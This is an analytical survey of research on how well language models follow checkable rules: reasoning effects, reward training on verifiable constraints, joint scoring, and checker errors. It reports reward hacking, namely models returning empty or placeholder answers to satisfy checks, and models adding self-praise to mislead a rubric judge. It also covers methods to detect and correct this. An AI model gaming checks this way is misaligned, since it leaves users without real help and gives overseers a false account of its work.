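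| Model | All rules followed | Correct without rules | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2% | 71.0% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1% | 59.8% | 36.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |

No model followed all the rules more often than Qwen3-14B. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B lost no accuracy, but it also ignored most of the rules.

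MathIF includes every problem in both conditions, so chance gains can offset chance losses. Qwen3-32B's share of correct answers fell by a relative 3.6%, close to the 4.2-point loss that remained for this model after subtracting the loss from padding. The problems and rules differ, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but both results suggest a small loss for this model.

Fu and colleagues interpret the small share of answers that were both correct and compliant as evidence of a trade-off. That share would also be small if correctness and compliance were unrelated. If DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complies 22% of the time and is correct 36% of the time, and the two are independent, only about 8% of its answers will be both.

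Comparing the same model before and after reasoning training gives better evidence. On IFEval, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct followed all the rules in 90.4% of prompts, while the reasoning model built on it did so in 78.7%. Two reasoning models built on 32-billion-parameter Qwen models scored below 60%, compared with about 80% for the original models.

Fu and colleagues also trained four base models. Qwen2.5-7B's per-prompt compliance on MathIF fell from 16.0% to 7.9% when it was trained to imitate long reasoning, and to 10.5% when it was instead rewarded for correct answers. Its average score on mathematics tests rose from 13.6% to 23.1% with imitation and to 28.4% with rewards. The other three models complied on about 10% of the 420 prompts before training and on at most nine fewer prompts afterwards, so their results are weak evidence.

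A model trained only on mathematics may lose some of its skill at following rules because it no longer practises that skill, however long its reasoning is. *Instructions are all you need* (2025) reports that training on constraints raised a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's scores by 6.4 to 9.0 points on three tests, so at least part of the loss is recoverable.

Fu and colleagues sorted three models' answers by reasoning length and found that compliance fell as the reasoning got longer. They suggest that the model loses track of a rule when too much text separates the rule from the answer.

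But harder problems also need longer reasoning. Qwen3-32B followed all the rules on 73.3% of the primary school problems and only 18.3% of the hardest competition problems. On some of the hardest problems, the model may have hit the 16,384-token limit before reaching an answer. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) found a similar link between difficulty and reasoning length in medical tasks. The items with the longest reasoning also had lower scores when the model answered without reasoning, so their difficulty explained part of the decline.

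A fairer test of the effect of length keeps the problems the same. Fu and colleagues made a 1.5-billion-parameter model think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it tried to stop. The more often they did this, the smaller the share of constraints it followed on the primary school problems. They also continued training the same model with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, it followed all the constraints in 19.0% of prompts and averaged 28.7% on mathematics tests. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, it followed all the constraints in 14.3% of prompts and averaged 39.8% on the tests. Both experiments are evidence that length itself reduces compliance, but they tested only one small model.

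Repeating the rules at the end of the reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's per-prompt compliance from 43.8% to 59.3% but lowered its accuracy from 70.0% to 63.8%. The gain in compliance fits the idea that the distance between the rules and the answer matters. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B lost 22 points of accuracy and gained less than one point of compliance per constraint. The researchers also added "Wait" before the repeated rules, so some of the lost accuracy may come from reopening finished reasoning.

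### Reasoning models in 2026

Some models let the user switch reasoning on and off, which separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of training. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran IFEval both ways on five Qwen3 models and four Hunyuan models from Tencent. The table gives per-prompt compliance for five of the nine models, and the share of prompts where the model passed in one mode and failed in the other.

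| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Prompts with a changed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 11.5% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 21.6% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 18.9% |

Reasoning slightly lowered compliance in all five Qwen3 models. It raised compliance in three Hunyuan models and made no difference in the fourth. Its effect depended more on the kind of rule than on the model. Reasoning helped with rules that require planning or counting across the whole answer, such as a required number of words or placeholders. It lowered compliance with rules that a single slip can break, such as a ban on commas, all capitals or an exact closing phrase.

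Senthil Kumar formed these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split was bound to appear there. The Hunyuan models are a fairer test, and all four show the same split. Their compliance rose by 11 to 20 points on the planning rules and fell by 5 to 10 points on the exact rules.

Much of the drop in compliance with exact rules seems to come from longer final answers, which give the model more chances to break a rule. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning reduced compliance with these rules by 8.5 points, but by only about 2 points among pairs of answers with similar lengths. That comparison drops the pairs whose length changed most, so it may understate the effect. Reasoning length itself was only weakly related to compliance, slightly negatively for planning rules and slightly positively for exact ones, which is evidence against the idea that more reasoning generally lowers compliance.

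In cases where a model broke an exact rule only with reasoning on, Senthil Kumar replaced part of its internal state from reading the prompt with the state from the run without reasoning. On average, this restored compliance in 32% to 58% of cases, depending on the model. Part of the failure therefore seems to arise before the model starts to reason, which the distance between the rule and the answer can't easily explain.

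Models also struggle to follow rules about the reasoning text itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) asked open reasoning models to keep their reasoning to a particular language, format or length, and even the best model followed the instructions in fewer than 25% of its reasoning texts.

In commercial models, reasoning is often associated with better compliance. *The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted 1,094 broken instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning and 1,202 without it. GPT-5 with medium reasoning broke the fewest, at 660.

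The difference is much larger on IFBench, which covers 58 kinds of checkable constraint, according to Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*. In May 2026, Ai2, which created the test, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 75.9% at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. Design for Online's *GPT-5.5 (Non-reasoning)* (2026), which republishes Artificial Analysis's data, gives 46.1% for the model without reasoning. Many IFBench rules require planning, such as writing sentences of equal length or placing a keyword at an exact position, so reasoning may help more with these than with a ban on commas.

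General ability does not guarantee a high score on IFBench either. Claude Opus 4.7 was near the top of Artificial Analysis's general ranking at the time, but it and two other leading Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, while Grok 4.20 with reasoning scored 82.9%.

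## Training models on constraints a program can check

A program that checks a rule in a test can also check it during training, so developers can reward a model directly for following rules. This training raises compliance, but in several experiments it also made answers worse, even for requests with no added rules, largely because the program does not evaluate the content.

### How the training works

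The method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers add one or more checkable constraints to an ordinary request and have the model write several answers. A program checks each answer and returns a reward, for example 1 if the answer meets the constraints and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely, and the process repeats with new prompts.

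A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same prompt. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, then

advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a tenant asks what to do about a broken boiler and forbids commas. One answer explains in 150 words how to check the pressure and reset the boiler, and when to call an engineer. Another says only "Call someone." Neither contains a comma, so both receive a reward of 1 and the same advantage.

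This reward can even favor empty answers, because a longer answer is more likely to contain a comma. Suppose the model writes two full answers and two empty ones, and one of the full answers contains a comma. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer without a comma gets an advantage of +0.58, and the one with a comma gets −1.73. The full answers therefore average −0.58 and the empty ones +0.58, which pushes the model towards empty answers like "Call someone."

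When a model earns more reward without doing the task better, researchers call it reward hacking or over-optimization. *IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) credits the developers of Tülu 3, a family of open models from 2024, with the first study of this problem in training on constraints a program can check. The developers dealt with it by stopping training when general abilities began to decline.

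### What happened to general quality

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench because they suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint rather than how to follow constraints in general. IFBench adds unfamiliar constraints, such as using twice as many statements as questions, to 300 user requests. Many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, but GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench.

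The gap between the tests is weak evidence of overfitting, because the new rules are also harder. A training experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained a model on IFEval's own constraints but changed the numbers in them. For example, the maximum number of sentences ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. The model did worse on IFEval than one trained on the same range as the test, so it had partly learned particular values. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test's range, and often better.

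For their main training runs, Pyatkin and colleagues combined IFEval's constraints with 29 new ones, which do not overlap with IFBench's. The reward for a prompt with n rules was

reward = v₁m₁w₁ + v₂m₂w₂ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here vᵢ is the result of the check for rule i, and the developers set the multiplier mᵢ and the weight wᵢ. The sum does not depend on how well the answer serves the request.

They also tried adding a preference reward. A separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, gives each answer a score S. If V is the reward from the checks, the final reward is

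- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less
- V if V is 0 or less

The threshold of 7 is roughly the reward model's average score. With one rule, a good boiler answer without commas would earn 2, and "Call someone" would earn 0.5. A full answer with one stray comma would earn 0, so this reward still ranks it below the unhelpful "Call someone".

The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already had ordinary instruction tuning. AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model to compare answers to general requests, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

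| Test | Before | Compliance reward only | With preference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1 | 92.2 | 86.1 |
| IFBench | 25.5 | 44.6 | 30.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 33.5 | 21.3 | 31.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.3 | 83.2 | not reported |
| MMLU | 68.7 | 66.4 | not reported |

The 12-point fall on AlpacaEval 2 is the most worrying result. The benchmark's requests have no added constraints, so training made the model's answers worse even when it did not have to sacrifice content to obey a rule.

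This training hardly reduced performance in mathematics. In *Precision over Diversity*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attribute a 76.8-point loss on GSM8K to it, but they wrongly compare the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with a low-scoring model that Pyatkin and colleagues trained directly from a base version.

In one example, a prompt asks what price reduction would maximise a flower shop's profit. It also requires at least 972 words, the word "interview" five times, at least six highlighted passages, and four keywords, including "shoulder". The trained model repeated the required words in bold over and over and never attempted the calculation.

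Adding the preference reward restored most of the lost quality, but the gain on IFBench fell from 19.1 points to 4.5. Pyatkin and colleagues report this mixed run after 1,100 steps with 8 answers per prompt, while they usually train for about 2,000 steps with 16. Shorter training may explain part of both the smaller gain and the smaller loss.

### Detecting empty answers

A model can exploit the check even when the rule is easy to follow. Guo and colleagues give the example of a request for a blog post title inside double angle brackets, "like `<<title>>`". If the program checks only for matching brackets, the model can earn the full reward by returning the literal text `<<title>>`.

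To measure how often this happens, the researchers wrote prompts, called trip wires, that invite such shortcuts. A program searches the answers for four kinds of exploitation: copied placeholders, lists of dummy entries, trivial repetition to reach a required count, and section markers with no real content. The hack rate is the share of these prompts for which the program finds at least one kind. The researchers kept this rate out of the reward because a model trained on it could learn to avoid detection.

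Their remedy is an intent check, in which another model, Qwen2.5-32B, works out what the user wants and judges whether the answer provides it. An answer earns a reward only if it passes this check and satisfies every constraint. The table shows the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, with the strict per-prompt compliance rate on IFEval.

| Training | IFEval | Hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 25.6% |
| Without the intent check | 90.0% | 27.6% |
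| With the intent check | 83.7% | 5.5% |

The check therefore reduced the hack rate by about four fifths. Guo and colleagues also credit it with lowering the rate from 14.5% to 7.6% in a larger model, but those figures are from before and after the whole training process, so they don't isolate the check's effect.

The untrained model already failed on a quarter of the traps, so the hack rate also includes ordinary mistakes with placeholders. The effect of training is clearer in a run that used only program checks, with no model judge for qualities such as style. The hack rate in that run peaked at 65.7%.

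Adding the intent check lowered the IFEval score by 6.3 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the higher score without it to exploitation, which is plausible, but they did not examine the answers that accounted for the difference. Their traps also catch only crude shortcuts. A fluent two-sentence answer to a question that needs ten sentences would pass, and might also pass a lenient intent check.

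### Rewards for rules that need judgement

Developers usually need a language model to judge the answers when they train on what researchers call soft constraints, such as a funny tone. Researchers disagree about whether these judges are accurate enough.

Zeng and colleagues (January 2026) argue that they generally aren't. They trained four models on checkable constraints, on soft constraints, or on both, with Qwen3-32B as the judge for the soft ones. The table gives average scores on five tests of instruction following.

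| Model | Before | Checkable only | Soft only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.6 | 57.9 | 55.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.0 | 64.7 | 62.4 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6 | 62.4 | 61.5 | 62.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.7 | 46.5 | 44.1 | 46.7 |

Training on checkable constraints alone had a higher average than training on the mixture for only two of the four models, and no difference exceeded 0.6 points, so the averages don't support their conclusion that it is consistently better. It did beat training on soft constraints alone every time, although checkable constraints made up only 22% of the data. Three of the five tests contain only checkable constraints, which favors training on them. On CFBench, which also tests soft constraints, the mixture did at least as well as checkable constraints alone for all four models.

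The evidence about the judge is stronger. Zeng and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of human experts. Qwen3-32B caught only 20.9% of the answers that broke soft constraints, while programs caught 81.2% of those that broke checkable ones. When each constraint was judged separately, Qwen3-32B caught 54.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 74.5%.

A judge that misses four violations out of five rewards many bad answers. In line with this, Qwen2.5-7B earned rewards about 4% higher when trained on soft constraints than on checkable ones, but scored about 2% lower on the tests. The researchers also replaced some of the programs' rewards, chosen at random, with full reward. Replacing up to 10% of them did no harm, but performance fell as the share grew further.

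Yet their most successful method keeps soft constraints. It limits each prompt to one, which makes judging easier, and drops prompts on which the model never earns a reward. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 64.8, compared with 57.9 when it trained on checkable constraints alone. The results are therefore better evidence for judging soft constraints accurately than for abandoning them.

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a more accurate judge. They used rubrics, which split a request into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer recommends five to eight hikes. They trained Llama 4 Maverick to answer these questions as human experts had. Its F1 score for agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.515 to 0.728, about level with OpenAI's o3-mini.

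With this judge supplying the reward, another copy of Llama 4 Maverick improved from 51.4% to 58.1% on the researchers' own test, which gives credit for a prompt only if the answer meets every criterion. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, its score rose from 37.4% to 40.3%.

A model can exploit even a rubric. In early experiments by He and colleagues, the model's answers included self-praise such as "all instructions are followed", which could mislead the judge. They then added two checks to every rubric: that the answer has no odd additions such as self-evaluation, and that it is complete. They report that this solved the problem, but give examples rather than a rate.

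They also found that rewarding only answers that met every criterion led to a higher score (58.1%) than giving partial credit (53.6%). The test favors the stricter reward because it gives no partial credit either. It also provides little evidence about content in general, since its designers avoided prompts that overlap with other skills such as factual accuracy.

*SEIF* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that using a model as a judge need not harm writing. It used frozen copies of the model being trained to judge its answers and remove contradictory prompts. Over three rounds, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 73.9% to 78.6% on IFEval and from 57.2 to 63.8 on WritingBench, a test of writing. The other four models' WritingBench scores changed by between −0.1 and +1.1, so none lost much, but large gains were not typical.

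*Instructions are all you need* replaces the large judge with a small classifier that needs no human labels. The classifier is trained on pairs of answers, in which the answer written with a constraint in the prompt is labeled compliant and the one written without it is labeled a violation. Some of these labels must be wrong, because a model may fail to follow a constraint or satisfy it by accident.

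### Bad rewards and real trade-offs

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, tested most directly whether the loss of quality comes from the rules or the reward. They trained Tülu 3 8B and two sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning on and off, rewarding only compliance. On IFBench, the average share of prompts on which the models followed every rule rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's average rating of how well the answers served the request itself fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

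Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the model followed the rules both before and after training. Its earlier answers to these prompts were better and still followed the rules, so the reward must have caused this loss, not the rules. On prompts where the model followed the rules only after training, quality fell by 2.05 points. Part of that loss may be necessary, because the earlier, better answers broke the rules.

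Yoon and colleagues explain what the reward leaves out with Bayes' rule:

p(answer | request, rules) ∝ p(rules followed | answer, request) × p(answer | request)

The first factor on the right concerns compliance, and the program's check is a proxy for it. The second factor is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which the usual reward does not include. "Call someone" scores high on the first factor but low on the second, because it is an unlikely reply to a detailed question about a boiler.

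Their method, CALIF, adds a rough measure of the second factor. The original model, before this training, calculates the average log-probability per token of each new answer, given the request without its rules. Call this ℓ. The researchers calculate the same number for two reference answers from the original model, one written with the rules (ℓ₀) and one without them (ℓ₁). If V is the share of rules followed and ℓ₀ is below ℓ₁, the reward is

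- V if ℓ is below ℓ₀
- V + 0.1 if ℓ is between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ and V is above 0
- 0 if ℓ is above ℓ₁

The upper limit is necessary because dull, repetitive text is highly predictable. When the researchers gave larger bonuses for higher probability without this limit, the model wrote long answers full of repeated phrases. The table shows the results for Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning.

| Training | All rules followed | Quality (1–10) | Average length in tokens |
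|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Compliance reward only | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Bonus without limits | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

A simpler remedy is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. But when the penalty was strong enough to preserve quality, the training achieved almost nothing, and compliance reached only 23.0%.

Across all five setups, CALIF raised compliance to 34.6% while quality stayed at 4.59. Models can therefore be trained on checkable rules without making their answers worse, and much of the loss in quality comes from a badly specified reward.

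But compliance rose by only 7.7 points, compared with 18 points under the compliance reward alone. Some of that 10-point difference probably came from empty answers that complied under the compliance reward alone. Some may also reflect a real trade-off, since some rules leave little room for a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. In the experiments by Yoon and colleagues, rules about individual words brought the largest gains in compliance and the largest losses of quality. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how good a compliant answer to these prompts can be.

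Rewards that take quality into account still differ in how they balance it against compliance. Tülu 3 8B reached 29.8% compliance and a quality score of 5.23 with CALIF, compared with 26.9% and 5.43 with a bonus from a stronger model judge. Qwen3-4B with reasoning showed the same pattern, reaching 43.3% and 4.95 with CALIF and 41.0% and 5.32 with the judge bonus. These differences are small, but they suggest that developers still have to choose how much compliance to give up for better answers.

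In *PARIF*, Mu, Wang and colleagues (2026) multiply the compliance reward by a correctness score, so an answer that fails to address the request earns nothing, however many rules it follows. Their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model improved by a relative 21.3% on six tests of instruction following and by 5.8% on six tests of reasoning. The second stage of training included mathematics questions, which may account for the gain in reasoning. Even so, the result shows that training can improve both abilities in one model, whereas training for reasoning alone often reduces compliance.

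Released models show signs of the same problem. Yoon and colleagues compared three OLMo 3 models before and after a stage of reinforcement learning that included checkable constraints, and found that compliance rose and quality fell in all three. That stage also trained other skills, so the constraints may not be the only cause. Frontier models with higher compliance on IFBench also tended to give worse answers. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a good explanation when given only the request, but when the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4,". It could have met that constraint by including five numbers in a good explanation.

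## Scoring compliance and usefulness together

DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer "No. 0 1 2 3 4," explains nothing, but a program that counts numbers would give it full marks. Another model might write a good explanation with six numbers instead of the required five and get no marks. Anyone choosing between the two models needs a rule for combining compliance with usefulness, and different rules can rank the models in opposite orders.

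### Five scoring rules

Suppose a test has n prompts. For the answer to prompt i, let cᵢ be 1 if it satisfies every constraint and 0 if it doesn't. Let qᵢ be its quality from 0 to 1, judged apart from the rules of form. C and Q are the averages of these numbers over all the prompts. There are at least five ways to use them:

- Two separate scores: report C and Q side by side.
- A weighted average: wC + (1 − w)Q, where w is the weight of compliance.
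- A gate, under which quality counts only if all constraints hold: (c₁q₁ + c₂q₂ + … + cₙqₙ) / n.
- A threshold on both: the share of answers with cᵢ = 1 and qᵢ ≥ t, where t is the lowest acceptable quality.
- A pairwise contest: a judge picks the better of two systems' answers to each prompt, but an answer that breaks a constraint loses automatically.

Suppose system A always complies, with an average quality of 0.55. System B complies 76% of the time, with an average quality of 0.76, and its answers are equally good whether or not they comply. The results of the threshold and the contest depend on more than these averages, so for those two rules the table also assumes that every answer has exactly its system's average quality and that the judge always picks the better answer.

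| Scoring rule | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores (C, Q) | 1.00, 0.55 | 0.76, 0.76 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.775 | 0.76 |
| Gate | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Threshold at quality 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Threshold at quality 0.6 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Contest between A and B | 0.24 | 0.76 |

A wins under the average and B wins under the gate, but small changes can reverse either result. If w is the weight on compliance, A's average is 0.55 + 0.45w, while B's is 0.76 at any weight, so A leads only when w is above 0.467. Lowering the weight from 0.50 to 0.45 would therefore make B the winner, and few developers could explain why they chose one value over the other.

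B's lead under the gate depends on the assumption that its compliant answers are as good as its others. Suppose instead that its compliant answers score 0.70 and the rest score 0.95. B's average quality is still 0.76, but its gate score falls to 0.76 × 0.70 = 0.53, which is below A's 0.55. In general,

gate score = C × Q + covariance of c and q

The covariance is negative when a system's compliant answers tend to be worse than its other answers, which is likely if the constraints reduce quality. Multiplying the two averages would then give the system too high a score, so testers should calculate the gate separately for each answer.

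### Which rule suits which use

Separate scores suit research and training because a single number can hide a large loss. When Yoon and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a compliance reward, its compliance nearly doubled and its quality almost halved. But with quality divided by 10, the average of the two scores (0.310 before, 0.315 after) and their product (0.088 before, 0.089 after) barely change. If the lowest possible rating, 1, counts as zero quality, both the average and the product fall instead.

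The gate suits output that other software reads, because the software can't use an answer in the wrong form. But the software can also detect the failure and ask the model again. If the attempts were independent, B would comply within two attempts 94% of the time, and its gate score would rise from 0.58 to 0.72.

Retries help less than they would if each attempt were independent. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) tested 15 models on prompts with 1 to 12 checkable constraints and gave three of the models five attempts at each prompt. The extra attempts raised the share of prompts with a fully compliant answer by at most 22 to 24 points, while independent attempts would be expected to raise it by 51 to 54. The models tended to repeat the same failure, so a developer who relies on retries should include them in the test.

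A gate also becomes less informative as the number of constraints grows. With eight constraints, Vasileva's models satisfied each one about 41% of the time on average but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of their answers. A gate would give the other 94% a score of zero, regardless of their quality. Multiplying quality by the share of constraints satisfied would keep more information, if a partly compliant answer has some value to the user.

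A weighted average fits cases where each violation does a fixed amount of harm, such as adding two minutes of editing for every text that is too long. However, an empty answer that breaks no rule still scores w, the weight on compliance. For a reader who forgives a slightly long summary, it makes more sense to start with the quality score and reduce it by, say, 10% when the summary exceeds the limit. An empty summary then scores zero because its quality score is zero.

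Vasileva also calculated partial credit for near misses, under which a 48-word answer to a request for 50 words scores about 0.96. For a rule against repeating any word, the models averaged 78.6% with partial credit, although only 28.4% of their answers fully complied. Partial credit is reasonable when users need only an approximate length, but it would be misleading for JSON that a program can't read.

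Setting a threshold on both scores gives the share of answers that could be used without further work. Such a score is easy to use with MathIF, the benchmark by Fu and colleagues, because a mathematics answer is either right or wrong. For an article, someone has to choose the lowest acceptable quality, and that choice can change the score a lot. In the example, A's score falls from 1.00 to zero when the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.6.

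The contest is useful when a judge can tell which of two answers is better but can't give either a reliable score. It measures only relative quality, so a system can win every contest with poor answers if its opponent's are worse.

### A contest with word limits

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark that scores length compliance and answer quality together. They took 802 general requests from AlpacaEval and added a word limit to each. The limit was the length of the shortest answer that GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large gave to the original request. The tested model competes against that shortest answer and loses if its own answer exceeds the limit by even one word. Otherwise, GPT-4 compares the two answers without seeing the limit.

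This design ensures that every limit is feasible, since the opponent's answer satisfies it. It also prevents a compliant answer from winning by being longer, because the opponent already uses all the words allowed. If GPT-4 tends to choose longer answers, that bias puts the tested model at a disadvantage.

The table shows results for six models. The last column, calculated here from the other two, gives the share of contests won among answers that stayed within the limit.

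| Model | Over the limit | Contests won | Won when compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 10.2% | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 39.0% | 35.7% | 58.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 37.0% | 32.9% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 49.3% | 29.2% | 57.6% |
| Mistral Large | 17.6% | 28.8% | 35.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.0% | 22.5% | 24.2% |

Llama-3-70B won most often because it usually kept to the limit, while GPT-4o won a larger share of the contests in which it complied. Llama's higher overall win rate is the better guide for text that has to fit a fixed space, but GPT-4o may have been more useful for readers who don't mind a few extra words. The last column is a rough measure of quality because each model complied on a different set of requests. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, broke the limit especially often when the limit was above 200 words. These models are all old, but the same calculation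 works for current ones.

Counting every answer over the length limit as a loss also affects how to interpret a training result. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues took pairs of better and worse answers, added word limits to the requests, and trained models to prefer the shorter answer whenever the better one was too long. Compared with training on the original pairs alone, this cut the share of Llama-2-70B's answers over the limit from 65.8% to 7.1% and raised its win rate from 4.6% to 13.6%. Among compliant answers, however, the win rate rose only from 13.5% to 14.6%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from fewer automatic losses, and there is little sign that the compliant answers got better.

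One of their examples shows how poor a compliant answer can be. A user asks for help improving their handwriting and limits the answer to 20 words. A Llama-3-8B model trained with the new method replies, "Yes, I'd be happy to help you improve your handwriting skills!" With a limit of 40 words, the same model recommends practicing regularly, paying attention to posture and grip, and using guidelines to keep the writing straight. At least two of these tips would fit in 20 words, so much of the loss was avoidable. The researchers also tested limits as low as a tenth of the original, but for those they report only how often models broke the limit, not how often they won.

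More recent tests have mostly scored compliance and usefulness separately, as LIFEBench does, or required success on both. AdvancedIF uses an all-or-nothing score, so an answer passes only if it meets every criterion. This score is easy to interpret when the criteria cover everything the user needs. If they cover only form and a few details, an answer can pass without being much use.

### Whether judges miss losses or exaggerate them

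Every joint score depends on a measure of quality, and the choice of measure can change the result more than the choice of scoring rule. In the study of word and punctuation bans, GPT-4o-mini's scores for Llama-3.1-8B's answers showed a quality loss of 3.5% when the answers were scored separately and 23.4% when they were scored side by side. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that separate scoring misses most of the loss.

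The two figures are not directly comparable, because the judge received different instructions. For single answers, it rated informativeness, depth, clarity and helpfulness, and was told to ignore formatting. For pairs, it was told to "be discriminating, use the full scale", and the researchers report only the change in comprehensiveness. Comprehensiveness should fall more than clarity when an answer gets shorter, so some of the gap between 3.5% and 23.4% would remain even if seeing both answers had no effect on the judge's scores.

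The ban on lists shows how much the instructions given to the judge may matter. Separate scoring showed no loss under this ban, while side-by-side scoring showed a loss of 12.9%. In the side-by-side scoring, the judge was told to consider whether an answer included a "structured explanation", so it might reasonably have taken a numbered list as evidence of structure and marked down an answer for obeying the ban.

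The average scores suggest that contrast also plays a part. GPT-4o-mini gave the free answers 8.54 out of 10 when scoring them alone and 9.22 when scoring them beside a constrained answer. The constrained answers fell from about 8.24 to 7.07. A free answer doesn't become more useful when shown beside a weaker one, so its increase of almost 0.7 points must come from contrast or from the change in instructions. That increase accounts for more than a third of the growth in the gap between the answers.

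Still, separate scoring clearly missed something. On the eight prompts where the researchers measured length and claims, Llama's answers under the comma ban were about half as long as its unconstrained answers and conveyed 55% of their claims. Some of the missing claims reflect ordinary variation, but a drop of only 5.4% in the separate scores seems too small. The averages for constrained answers stayed between 7.94 and 8.54 under every ban, so most of these answers would have passed a threshold of 7, and a tester would have concluded that the bans were harmless.

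Side-by-side judging doesn't create an apparent loss whenever there is a constraint, since the base models' unconstrained answers won only about half of their pairs. The direction of the side-by-side results is therefore credible, but their size is less certain. The human ratings can't be used to determine the size, because the raters also saw both answers together.

To directly compare scoring answers separately with scoring them in pairs, researchers could take a set of good answers, delete a quarter of the claims from each, and edit what remains so that it still reads well. Judges would then score the originals and the shortened versions both ways, with the same instructions. The method whose scores most closely match the size of the deletion would be better for measuring the effect of constraints.

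A judge's preference for length causes a different error. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for it with a statistical model that estimates how often an answer would win if it were as long as its opponent. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction raised the correlation of AlpacaEval's rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which are based on people's votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

The correction can fail for models whose answers all have similar lengths. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that estimating the effect of length requires both long and short answers from each model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues also found they could move one model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking for different lengths.

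If a constraint shortens an answer by removing useful content, correcting the score for length may hide part of that loss as well as removing the judge's bias toward longer answers. It is safer to compare the constrained answer with another of similar length, or to count the useful points in each.

### What checkers get wrong

A program that checks constraints gives the same result every time, but that result may be wrong. Vasileva audited the failures recorded by an earlier version of her benchmark, which had 30 kinds of constraint, and found that 5,733 of the failures (10.2%) were questionable. The table gives the five most common causes.

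| What the model did | Why the program failed it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Added a note about the rule | The note itself broke a rule | 3,721 |
| Used headings or bold type | It read # or * as the first character | 892 |
| Included a code block | It counted the code as sentences or words | 503 |
| Wrote a numbered list | It took "1." for the end of a sentence | 379 |
| Found another valid solution to a puzzle | It accepted only one solution | 234 |

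The counts for all eight causes add up to more than 5,733, presumably because some failures had several causes. In one example, a model writes an essay without the letter "j" and then adds a note saying that it avoided the letter "j". The program marks the answer as a failure because the note contains a "j". Such notes caused 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures on this rule.

Whether this is an error depends on how the answer is used. The prompt banned the letter from the whole response, "no exceptions", so the program correctly applied the literal rule. If a website publishes the response automatically, the note appears on the page and the answer fails. If a person reads it in a chat window and copies only the essay, the answer has served its purpose. IFEval's loose check would accept the answer if the note is its last line, but it would also accept some answers whose last line contains a real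 violation.

Vasileva had models put the final answer between two tags and checked only the text between them. This solved the problem with notes but created others. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the tags in only 47% of its answers. When the tags were missing, the program checked the whole response, including any reasoning, and many constraints failed together. As a result, few of Gemini's answers were partly compliant, and its compliance rate per prompt (39.4%) was almost as high as its rate per constraint (42.1%).

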